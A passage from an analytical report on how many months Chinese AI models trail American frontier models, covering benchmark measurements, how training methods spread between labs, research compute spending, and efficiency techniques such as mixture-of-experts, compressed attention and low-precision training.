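Private tests could also understate the gap. Keeping questions secret stops a developer from training on them, but not from training on similar tasks, so a model could be overrated on private tests too, and worse at real work than any benchmark shows. On balance, the private lag is probably somewhat shorter than 8 to 10 months, but it would take many of these errors at once to bring it down to the public figure.

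A later change to the Intelligence Index was a rough experiment. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave 45% of the weight to tests with private tasks or answers. It raised that to 60% in version 5, on 27 October 2026, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12.

The change hurt Kimi K3.1 Pro most. Moonshot had released the model four days earlier, and it scored 55 under the old version. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and that GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both had 53. Under the new version, K3.1 Pro dropped to 46, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57.

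Besides increasing secrecy, the company removed three tests, added two and revised others. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) attributes the wider gap partly to the greater weight on agentic tasks. One of the new tests, FrontierCode 2.0, is private and measures whether software maintainers would accept a model's changes to their code. According to 杨, the Chinese models K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 25.5% and 28% on it, about level with the 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

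K3 had also done well on a private test in July. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked it second on AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects that no outsider has seen. Its Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, was 1543, compared with 1574 for Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 31-point difference means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 54% of the time. K3 scored 727 points higher than Kimi K2.6, a gain that Moonshot can't have got by memorising the answers.

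Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top five places in Version 5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon follows at 50, only 4 points above K3.1 Pro. Google has a large stock of chips, so compute alone can't explain the 12-point gap between K3.1 Pro and the leader.

### What the scores leave out

Two models with the same score may need very different amounts of computing power to reach it. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens on the older version of the Intelligence Index, while the median comparable model generated 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. K3 took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. A developer that makes up for a weaker model with longer reasoning will rank well on a leaderboard but run short of chips when millions of people use the model.

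scaling01 makes a similar point about size. K3 may have nearly twice as many parameters as Opus 4.8, so matching it on some tests isn't much of a feat of design. Only Anthropic knows the true size, however, and K3 wasn't always the expensive option. On the Intelligence Index it cost $0.94 per task, about half the price of Opus 4.8.

Benchmark comparisons also date a capability from a model's release, although its developer has it earlier. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. The public got Fable 5, which has an ECI of 160 and so is roughly as capable, on 9 June, three and a half months after that internal access began. scaling01 suspects that American developers were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty over skills useful for cyberattacks and weapons, and guesses that more thorough safety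 testing adds another month.

Chinese developers also finish their models before they release them, so only the difference between the two delays matters:

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the leader waits three and a half months to release a finished model and the follower waits one month, the true lag is two and a half months longer than the published lag. A measured lag of five months would then be seven and a half. But nobody outside Moonshot or DeepSeek knows how long their models wait, and one case at Anthropic doesn't show how long American companies normally wait.

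Some of the people best placed to judge China's position are pessimistic about it. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in January 2026, when Chinese open-weight models were attracting a lot of praise, that the gap might be widening. He had little commercial reason to talk down his own side, so the remark is more credible than it would be from an American executive. But he was giving an impression, not a measurement, and he spoke before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were released.

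### The case that the lag really is short

Tuning a model to a benchmark is only a trick if the benchmark has nothing to do with real work. Several public benchmarks resemble work that people pay for, and a developer that trains hard for such tasks ends up with a model that is good at them. On GDPval-AA, which consists of realistic professional tasks, Artificial Analysis rated K3 at 1668, above Opus 4.8 (1600) and GPT-5.5 (1494) but below Fable 5 (1760). K3 came first on a test of routine office software, with 53%. The Decoder reports that K3 beat every other model by a wide margin in a contest in which people vote on web pages.

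The best answer to this is that the valuable tasks keep changing. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that open-weight models make a task far cheaper once they can do it, but the best closed models move on to still more valuable tasks, so the others are always catching up. On this view, K3's success at office work is real, but the lag that matters is in tasks that models have only just learned to do. The results in mathematics and cybersecurity fit this view.

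The lag has also shortened over time on most measures. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used the Intelligence Index and found that the lag of the best open-weight models peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days behind, K3 at 95 days and K3.1 Pro at 64 days. On the ECI, however, Epoch AI once put the average lag at three months, and its figure for 2026 is four months.

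The analysis of 17 benchmarks contradicts the first of these. It found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since then, on both private and public benchmarks. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than a month apart, but the lag shrinks if measured from V3 and is more likely to grow if measured from R1.

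Even the largest of the general backward-looking estimates of the lag, 8 to 10 months, is below the 11 months that a tenfold compute gap predicts. The lag also hasn't grown much while American companies have been buying chips on an enormous scale. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because at twelvefold yearly growth, a rise of about 23% in the American advantage, say from 10 to 12 times, would add only a month to the lag.

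The newest figures again depend on the date chosen. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so Raschka put the lag at 93 days. K3.1 Pro then had 337 points on the Progress Index, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Open-weight models are evidently no longer a good stand-in for Chinese models in general, since the two countries' best open models are three months apart.

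K3.1 Pro also allows an early check on the July forecasts, which were for a catch-up time of nine to eleven months. It came out on 23 October, six and a half months after Mythos Preview, and scored higher on the Progress Index than Fable 5, the public model closest to Mythos Preview. The forecasts haven't strictly failed, because they concerned the ECI, on which K3.1 Pro might do worse. Counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's own staff could already use Mythos Preview, the catch-up took almost eight months.

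## Whether American labs hold methods that others cannot copy

The lag formula assumes that Chinese developers use the same methods as American ones. If American developers had methods that Chinese developers could not copy, Chinese models should trail by more than the 11 months that a tenfold compute gap predicts. They trail by less, so a large American advantage in methods is unlikely. A small one could exist if Chinese developers make up for it in some other way.

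The argument that others can copy American labs' methods is that AI methods spread within months. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, Chinese labs publish much of what they do, and once one lab has shown that something works, the others know what to try. The opposing argument is that finding new methods takes a lot of chips and good researchers, that American developers can afford more of both, and that they have become more secretive.

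### How DeepSeek matched o1

The best-known example of a method spreading is the reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) but didn't explain how it was done. OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from users, partly for "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train their models on it.

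DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek published results for both R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 was ahead on only six. DeepSeek also published its training method, while most frontier developers have disclosed little about how they train reasoning models.

The recipe in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts from V3, a general model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024. For each question in the training set, the model writes 16 answers. Software gives each answer a reward for being correct and for following the required format, then calculates its advantage:

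advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The training program makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far the model can change at once. Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

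This first version's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 itself in four stages, described in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*. DeepSeek first trained V3 on some readable examples of reasoning, then ran the reinforcement learning. It then retrained the model on about 800,000 examples, including the best of the resulting answers, and finally ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness.

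If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of o1's training compute is right, DeepSeek matched OpenAI with a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute.

R1's total is more certain, and almost all of it is V3's pre-training. Epoch AI estimated that the main round of reinforcement learning took another 6 × 10²³ operations, about a fifth as much as the pre-training. This was probably far too high, because Epoch guessed from DeepSeek's earlier work that each training step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. A fuller version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives 32 questions with 16 answers each, or about 5 million answers over the whole run. Even if the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the run would have taken less than 1% of the compute that went into V3. A developer that had a good base model and knew what to do therefore needed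 very little extra compute to use o1's method.

Reasoning training was also quick to adopt because developers can add it to a finished model. A new pre-training method would have required DeepSeek to train another model from scratch, and V3's pre-training took 55 days.

R1 is an imperfect test of how fast secrets spread. OpenAI must have had a working o1 for some time before announcing it, so DeepSeek was more than 130 days behind. DeepSeek had also published its reinforcement learning algorithm in earlier work, so it may have been on the way to a reasoning model anyway. It reports that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have helped.

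American rivals may have reproduced the method even faster. Epoch AI heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic did so within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. That would make sense if know-how spreads most easily between neighbouring companies whose staff know each other.

### What spreads, and to whom

An older case shows how far outsiders can get with only a broad outline of a method. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day that RoseTTAFold came out. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a common measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. RoseTTAFold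 had used perhaps half the compute, which may explain some of the ten-point gap. The rest is a fair illustration of what secrecy protects, since outsiders could work out the main idea but not all the details that made it work so well.

Chinese labs learn from each other as well as from American ones. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, which draws on off-the-record conversations in Beijing in early 2026, describes a division of labour in which DeepSeek supplies an open base model close to the frontier and other labs improve on it through post-training. People told the author that Moonshot had built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek's V3 and that Z.ai had built GLM-5 on V3.2. One said some colleagues at their own lab thought months of experiments could achieve less than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

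If this is right, several Chinese labs benefit from one lab's pre-training research, which partly offsets the disadvantage of dividing the country's chips among them. But these claims are unverified, and AI Proem itself points to evidence that the other labs do a great deal of their own work. Moonshot started from its own Kimi K2 base model and trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for all of V3's pre-training. Moonshot therefore probably took DeepSeek's design rather than its trained weights.

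According to the same conversations, the companies that sell training data may be another route. A leading American developer might pay about $10 million for a set of expertly labelled examples and get one or two months of exclusive use. After that, Chinese labs could allegedly buy part of the same set for $1–2 million. If so, some of the lag comes from waiting for the exclusivity to expire, and American developers could lengthen it by paying for a longer period.

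American labs can also learn from DeepSeek's releases, so Chinese openness helps Chinese labs keep up with each other more than it helps them catch up with American labs.

### The leaders' advantage in research

Developers use more of their research compute for experiments, artificial training data and models that never come out than for the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclose their spending on research computing. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from the number of operations, the speed of the chips, how fully developers typically use them, and rental prices.

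| Developer and period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs | Left for experiments and other research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

OpenAI could therefore spend 24 times as much on experiments as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. If new methods come from experiments, OpenAI should find more of them.

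But the table also shows why copying is attractive. A follower that could skip the experiments and do only the final run would need about a tenth of what OpenAI spent, which would cancel out a tenfold compute gap. MiniMax and Z.ai are clearly far from that. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs is what you would expect if it copied more, but that share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

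The leading American labs also pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring spreads know-how in both directions, but a company that can outbid its rivals will usually gain more know-how than it loses. Epoch AI notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which both have plenty of compute.

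DeepSeek has nevertheless been good at keeping its staff. *DeepSeek-R1* marks which of its authors had left by the time of the fuller version, and none of the 18 core contributors had. In early 2026, however, AI Proem heard that rivals had poached some critical people.

American labs can protect their methods best when rivals can't see the results. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* attributes Tang Jie's warning that the gap might be widening to his belief that American companies have many unreleased models. A Chinese lab can't set out to match a model it has never heard of. It could copy o1 partly because OpenAI had publicly said that it worked.

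### Methods that work better with more chips

Some methods favour the leading labs even when every lab knows about them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model pre-training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured by what factor each invention cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance.

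Researchers began with a small Transformer and removed its improvements one at a time. Most of these had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so multiplying them together gave a factor of 21.7 over the LSTM, the design that came before the Transformer, while the measured total was 7.9.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. According to Epoch AI's account, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, a developer with ten times as much compute gets an efficiency gain about 2.6 times as large from switching to Transformers.

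Extrapolating to a notable 2023 model, trained with about 10²² operations, suggests that the switch to Transformers cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by about 2.6. Together, these changes cut it by a factor of roughly 3,360. The benefits of the first two depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total reduction on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods has helped large developers much more than small ones.

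That advantage comes from chips rather than secrets, since Google published the Transformer in 2017. But it could also help create secrets, because a method that saves a lot of compute in a huge training run may look unremarkable in a small experiment. A lab with few chips might try such a method and give up on it. The leading labs would then find methods that their rivals miss, and keep them secret until someone discloses them.

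The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so estimates of the largest savings extrapolate over at least five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls heroic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* considered the same idea but lacked the data to test it. The experiments also covered only pre-training and inventions up to 2023, so they don't show whether newer kinds of reinforcement learning depend on scale in the same way.

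A different experiment suggests that training data matters more than model design. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast published a study by Han and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who runs the podcast. They trained small models using combinations of public model recipes and public data collections, both from 2019 to 2025. Moving from the oldest data to the newest reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for moving from the oldest recipe to the newest.

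This supports an argument Patel made on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June. A follower can extract data from a rival's public model, but not training tricks or fine details of the design. If those tricks drove most of the progress, catching up would be harder than it has been. However, the largest run in the experiment was about 300,000 times smaller than V3's pre-training. Patel and Han also think that careful data selection matters less for large models, and that the main value of new designs is to make very large training runs possible.

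### Looking for a secret sauce

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure secrets directly. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Then they fitted the equation

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

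The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures whatever makes one company's models regularly better than expected from their compute and release date. The remainder is specific to each model. A term's compute multiplier is 10 raised to the power of the term divided by 0.79.

Shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Performance, measured in log-odds, rose by 2.5 from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The growth in compute alone would have added 2.9, and the difference between the two companies' developer terms only 0.3. The actual rise was smaller because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards.

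The study also found large differences between companies, but these are weak evidence that the leading labs have methods others cannot copy. Microsoft got 60.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as a group of small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Yet Microsoft did not have the most capable models, and the biggest differences were among smaller models. A company can do well with those by using widely known techniques, such as training on carefully made data or on a larger model's answers.

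The coefficients imply multipliers of about 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic and 7 for Alibaba's Qwen. At face value, OpenAI was 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek but only 1.5 times as efficient as Alibaba. But the estimate for OpenAI is so imprecise that the company may have been no more efficient than the small developers. A lasting 4.6-fold advantage in methods, combined with ten times the compute, would also produce a lag of over 18 months at the illustrative growth rates, but Epoch AI has never measured a lag longer than 14 months.

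Efficiency also varied among models from the same company. After allowing for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If company secrets were the main reason some models are more efficient than others, models from the same company should be more alike than that.

The data exclude reasoning models and use rough outside estimates of compute for many closed models. Mertens and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that, up to early 2025, American labs had a large advantage in pre-training that others couldn't copy. But they can't rule out such an advantage in post-training, which has produced much of the progress since.

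### How many months secrets are worth

Suppose a follower learns each new method d months after the leader starts using it. If methods improve by a factor of a each year and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g, the delay adds

extra lag in months = d × ln(a) / ln(g)

The illustrative rates were a = 3 and g = 12. Epoch AI's best guess is that methods and data together improve about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. With fourfold growth in hardware, that makes g = 40.

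| Delay in using new methods | Extra lag if methods improve threefold a year | Extra lag if they improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (one training run) | 1.3 months | 1.9 months |
| 4.3 months (o1 to R1) | 1.9 months | 2.7 months |
| 7 months (AlphaFold 2 to RoseTTAFold) | 3.1 months | 4.4 months |
| 12 months | 5.3 months | 7.5 months |

In the known cases, copying a method took between four and seven months. If these cases are typical, Chinese models would be about two to four months closer to the frontier had American developers shared every method as soon as they began using it. That estimate is probably too high, since part of the delay is the time a training run takes, and many useful methods are public from the start. It could be too low if the leaders have important methods that nobody else has noticed. But the lag has not clearly grown since 2024, even though the leaders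 have disclosed little about their reasoning models in that time.

Nobody has a good measurement of how fast methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated a four- to fivefold yearly gain in efficiency from two families of Llama models, with ranges from almost no gain to tenfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several well-known estimates agree only by coincidence, because they measure different things. The faster rate would leave less to explain, since at g = 40 a tenfold compute gap alone would produce a lag of seven and a half months, close to the measured average.

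The estimate of two to four months assumes that methods keep leaking. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's. Absorption closes about 11% of the capability gap each month. With a six-month lag, 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower still needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to absorb as it gets closer. These numbers are illustrative, since Gan took the six- and twelve-month figures from a scenario and fitted the rest to them. But if the true share were close to 81%, stopping the leaks would hurt Chinese developers far more than current secrecy does. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also says that secrecy could slow followers substantially, but predicts that they will catch up in the long run as long as some progress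 is shared.

Any methods that American labs keep secret make the short lag more surprising. At the original growth rates, a seven-month lag behind a rival with ten times the compute left a factor of 2.3 unexplained. If Chinese developers also get their methods 4.3 months late, the factor rises to about 3.5, and they must be making up that factor through greater efficiency of their own or help from American models.

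## The view that scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient

Chinese developers may have learned to waste less compute because they were short of chips, which could explain some or all of the remaining factor of two to four. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that export controls and smaller budgets kept Chinese labs from competing on the amount of compute, so they concentrated on getting more out of limited chips and memory. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a similar argument from Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group. Burke thinks American labs at first spent large amounts of compute on an inefficient kind of attention, while Chinese labs had to find a kind that needed less.

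The case for this view rests mostly on Chinese labs' use of mixture-of-experts designs, attention methods that need less compute, and low-precision arithmetic. The labs didn't invent all of these techniques, but they have developed them considerably and published the details.

### Running only part of the model

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In a conventional, or dense, model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small network called the router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs.

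*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Each layer has 384 experts, six of which process any given token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Only 49 billion parameters, or 3% of the total, are active for each token.

This matters because training compute depends on the active parameters rather than the total:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

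DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, using about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would have needed 33 times as many operations for the same tokens. The true saving in computation is smaller, because the dense model would probably be more capable. A fairer comparison is between DeepSeek's V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that uses all 405 billion for every token. V3 used about an eleventh of the arithmetic per token and performed better, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

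Moonshot has gone in the same direction. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on Moonshot's technical report, records that adding experts reduced the model's prediction errors without increasing computation. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 of them at a time. But Moonshot's model card lists 104 billion active parameters for K3, up from 32 billion in *Kimi K2* (2025), so each token takes over three times as much arithmetic.

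The drawback of the design is that all the experts have to be held in memory, spread over many chips that must constantly send tokens to one another. That suits a chip like the H20, which has high memory bandwidth, better than it suits the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. The H800 is an export version of the H100 with the same computing power but slower links between chips, as the research firm SemiAnalysis notes.

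DeepSeek V4 divides the experts into waves. The chips compute one wave while the data for the next is being sent, so slow links delay the work much less. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. It is the clearest example of a technique that helps most on the hardware that export controls left to Chinese labs. Moonshot, by contrast, recommends running K3 on tightly linked groups of at least 64 chips, a setup poorly suited to scarce hardware.

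### Cheaper attention

For every token it reads, a model calculates a key, which is used to measure the token's relevance to other tokens, and a value, which holds the information the token can contribute to them. The model stores keys and values in memory to avoid recalculating them. It compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so both the memory it needs and the computation for each new token grow with the length of the text.

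DeepSeek's latent attention, used in V3, stores one short list of numbers per token, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values. *How DeepSeek Did It* reports that V3 uses 70 kilobytes of memory per token, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7 gigabytes in V3 and 52 in the Llama model.

Sparse attention, which DeepSeek added in V3.2, mainly saves computation. A quick, crude search scores all the earlier tokens, and the model then computes full attention only over the best matches.

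V4 also compresses the text, using two kinds of layer that mostly alternate. One kind merges every four tokens into one entry, searches the entries for the 1,024 most relevant and applies full attention to those. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all of them. Both also use the last 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

To see what this saves, take a text of a million tokens and a model with V4-Pro's 61 layers. A common form of attention stores a key and a value for each of eight groups, with 128 numbers in each and two bytes per number:

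8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per token in each layer

Over 61 layers, that makes 250 kilobytes per token, or 250 gigabytes for the whole text, more than three H100s can hold. In V4-Pro, one compressed entry serves as both key and value. It has 512 numbers, of which 64 take two bytes each and the rest take one, so it occupies 576 bytes. Layers of the first kind store one entry for every four tokens, or 144 bytes per token, and layers of the second kind store only 4.5 bytes per token. With about 30 layers of each kind, the total is 4.5 gigabytes for the whole text. The index for the search adds a little more, bringing the total close to DeepSeek's own figure of about 2% of the common design, or 5 gigabytes.

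The improvement over DeepSeek's previous model is smaller but still large. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of the memory V3.2 uses for the text and 27% of the computation V3.2 uses for each new token. These reductions matter much less on short texts, because attention is then a small part of the computation and the model still uses 49 billion active parameters for every token.

Kimi K3 uses a different method in 69 of its 93 layers. These layers update a fixed-size memory as they process text, so it doesn't grow with the text. The other 24 use a form of latent attention. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, also from DeepLearning.AI, an experimental Moonshot model with this kind of fixed-size memory cut memory use by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

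Moonshot has also accepted slightly worse quality to save compute. Kimi K2 has 64 attention heads, the units that compare tokens in parallel, while DeepSeek's V3 has 128. *Read on Kimi-K2* reports that doubling the number would have reduced prediction error by only 0.5 to 1.2% but increased computation by 83% on a 128,000-token text.

### Fewer bits per number

AI models commonly store each number in 16 bits. Using 8 bits halves the memory needed and the traffic between chips, and an H800 can do 8-bit arithmetic up to twice as fast. But 8-bit numbers are less precise, and rounding errors can build up during training and spoil the model. DeepSeek trained V3 using 8 bits for much of the arithmetic and more bits where errors would do damage.

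Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the format Moonshot uses gives each small block of parameters a shared scale. If the scale is 1/128, a parameter of 0.023 corresponds to 2.94. The nearest available value is 3, so the chip uses 3/128, or 0.0234. To stop such errors from hurting the model, developers use quantisation-aware training. The training program keeps a precise copy of the parameters. At each step, it measures the mistakes the model makes with rounded parameters and corrects the precise copy, so the model gradually learns parameters that still work well after rounding.

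K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits but only about 1.4 at 4 bits, although some parts of the model keep higher precision. The smaller size makes K3 much easier to serve, but 4-bit weights did little for pre-training because Moonshot introduced them only at the start of post-training. DeepSeek did the same with V4's experts. *DeepSeek-V4* adds that the model's combination of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers runs no faster on today's chips than 8-bit numbers alone, though future chips could make it a third more efficient. For now, 4-bit weights save memory but not computing power, which is what Chinese developers lack most.

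### What the $5.6 million paid for

The most famous evidence of Chinese efficiency is DeepSeek's statement that training V3 cost $5.6 million. Epoch AI reconstructed most of that figure from DeepSeek's technical report. Training on each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on 2,048 H800 chips, or about 180,000 chip-hours. V3's 14.8 trillion tokens therefore required 2.66 million chip-hours, which cost $5.3 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The rest went to extending the model to longer texts and post-training it.

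The figure is believable. V3's pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is a third of an H800's maximum at 16-bit precision and a sixth of its maximum at 8-bit, so DeepSeek didn't need to use its chips with extraordinary efficiency. Epoch AI considers the reported numbers "if anything high" for such a design. The run was cheap mainly because V3 has few active parameters.

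But DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is what it would cost to rent chips for one successful training run. NBC New York notes that DeepSeek excluded earlier research and test runs. The figure also leaves out salaries, data, failed runs and the purchase of the chips. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the low-cost story "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" in an interview reported by Fortune (2025), because DeepSeek seemed to have counted only the final round of training.

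SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. Those figures cover all the chips DeepSeek shared with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which the two companies also used to serve users and trade securities, so they don't measure the cost of V3 alone. A better guess at V3's development cost comes from MiniMax and Z.ai, where final training runs took 12 to 23% of research compute. If the same was true of V3, the research compute used to develop it cost $25–45 million, excluding salaries.

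The dispute reopened in September 2026, when the FBI and two other American agencies alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models and that this let it understate the cost. Osmonbekov reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". If the agencies are right, the chip-hours could still be correct, but they would leave out the value of what DeepSeek took from its rivals.

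*China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) says that leading Chinese models cost perhaps a tenth as much to train as American ones. The two sides' compute differs by roughly the same ratio, so the lower cost by itself shows only that the Chinese training runs are smaller. It would be evidence of efficiency only if the resulting models were equally good.

### Whether the advantage lasts

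A technique that helps all labs equally doesn't change the gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese methods can therefore narrow that gap only until American labs adopt them, probably within months, unless the methods help more on the hardware that Chinese labs have.

Chinese labs also borrow ideas from American ones. *DeepSeek-V4* credits OpenAI with a method of clamping extreme values that helped to stabilise V4's training, and with an adjustment to V4's attention mechanism. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released eight months before V4, was already a mixture-of-experts model with 4-bit expert weights. American labs also have good reason to save compute, because they serve enormous numbers of users and pay for every chip. They disclose so little about their best models that outsiders can't check Burke's claim that they were slower to adopt efficient attention.

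American labs find it harder to benefit from techniques that suit scarce hardware, but these techniques mostly make up for a disadvantage. If slow links leave a chip idle for a third of the time and better scheduling removes the wait, the Chinese lab has only caught up with what a rival with fast links already gets from each unit of processing power. The same goes for work on Huawei's chips, which American labs don't need to use.

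Moonshot claims that a new architecture, better training methods and better data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into capability as K2, which came out a year earlier. At the illustrative rate used in this report, everyone's methods improve threefold a year, so Moonshot needed roughly that gain to keep pace. The comparison is loose, because the general rate may include improvements in post-training that Moonshot's figure leaves out. Even so, a large gain over K2 doesn't show that Moonshot became more efficient relative to its competitors.

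### Price and tokens per task

Chinese models are famous for being cheap. Wu and Zhou (2026) calculated in *Token经济，中国账本* that 100 million tokens of typical agent use cost about 1,200 yuan on Claude Fable 5 and under 7 yuan on DeepSeek's V4-Flash. But the two models differ greatly in ability, and a weaker model may need more tokens, or several attempts, to finish the same job.

The useful comparison is between models of similar ability. Imagine a curve that shows the lowest cost at which anyone can buy each level of capability. A cheap, weaker model on this curve is just a different choice, and American developers sell small models too. Chinese developers are more efficient only if their models cost less at the same level. Artificial Analysis' cost per task helps here because it includes the number of tokens as well as their price. These are the figures for mid-2026:

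| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.95 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 50 | $0.028 |

K3 looks very efficient compared with Fable 5, but only about as efficient as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored two points more for nine cents more. K3 also used tokens more efficiently than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. Artificial Analysis found that K3 needed 132 million tokens for the whole index, down from 166 million for K2.6.

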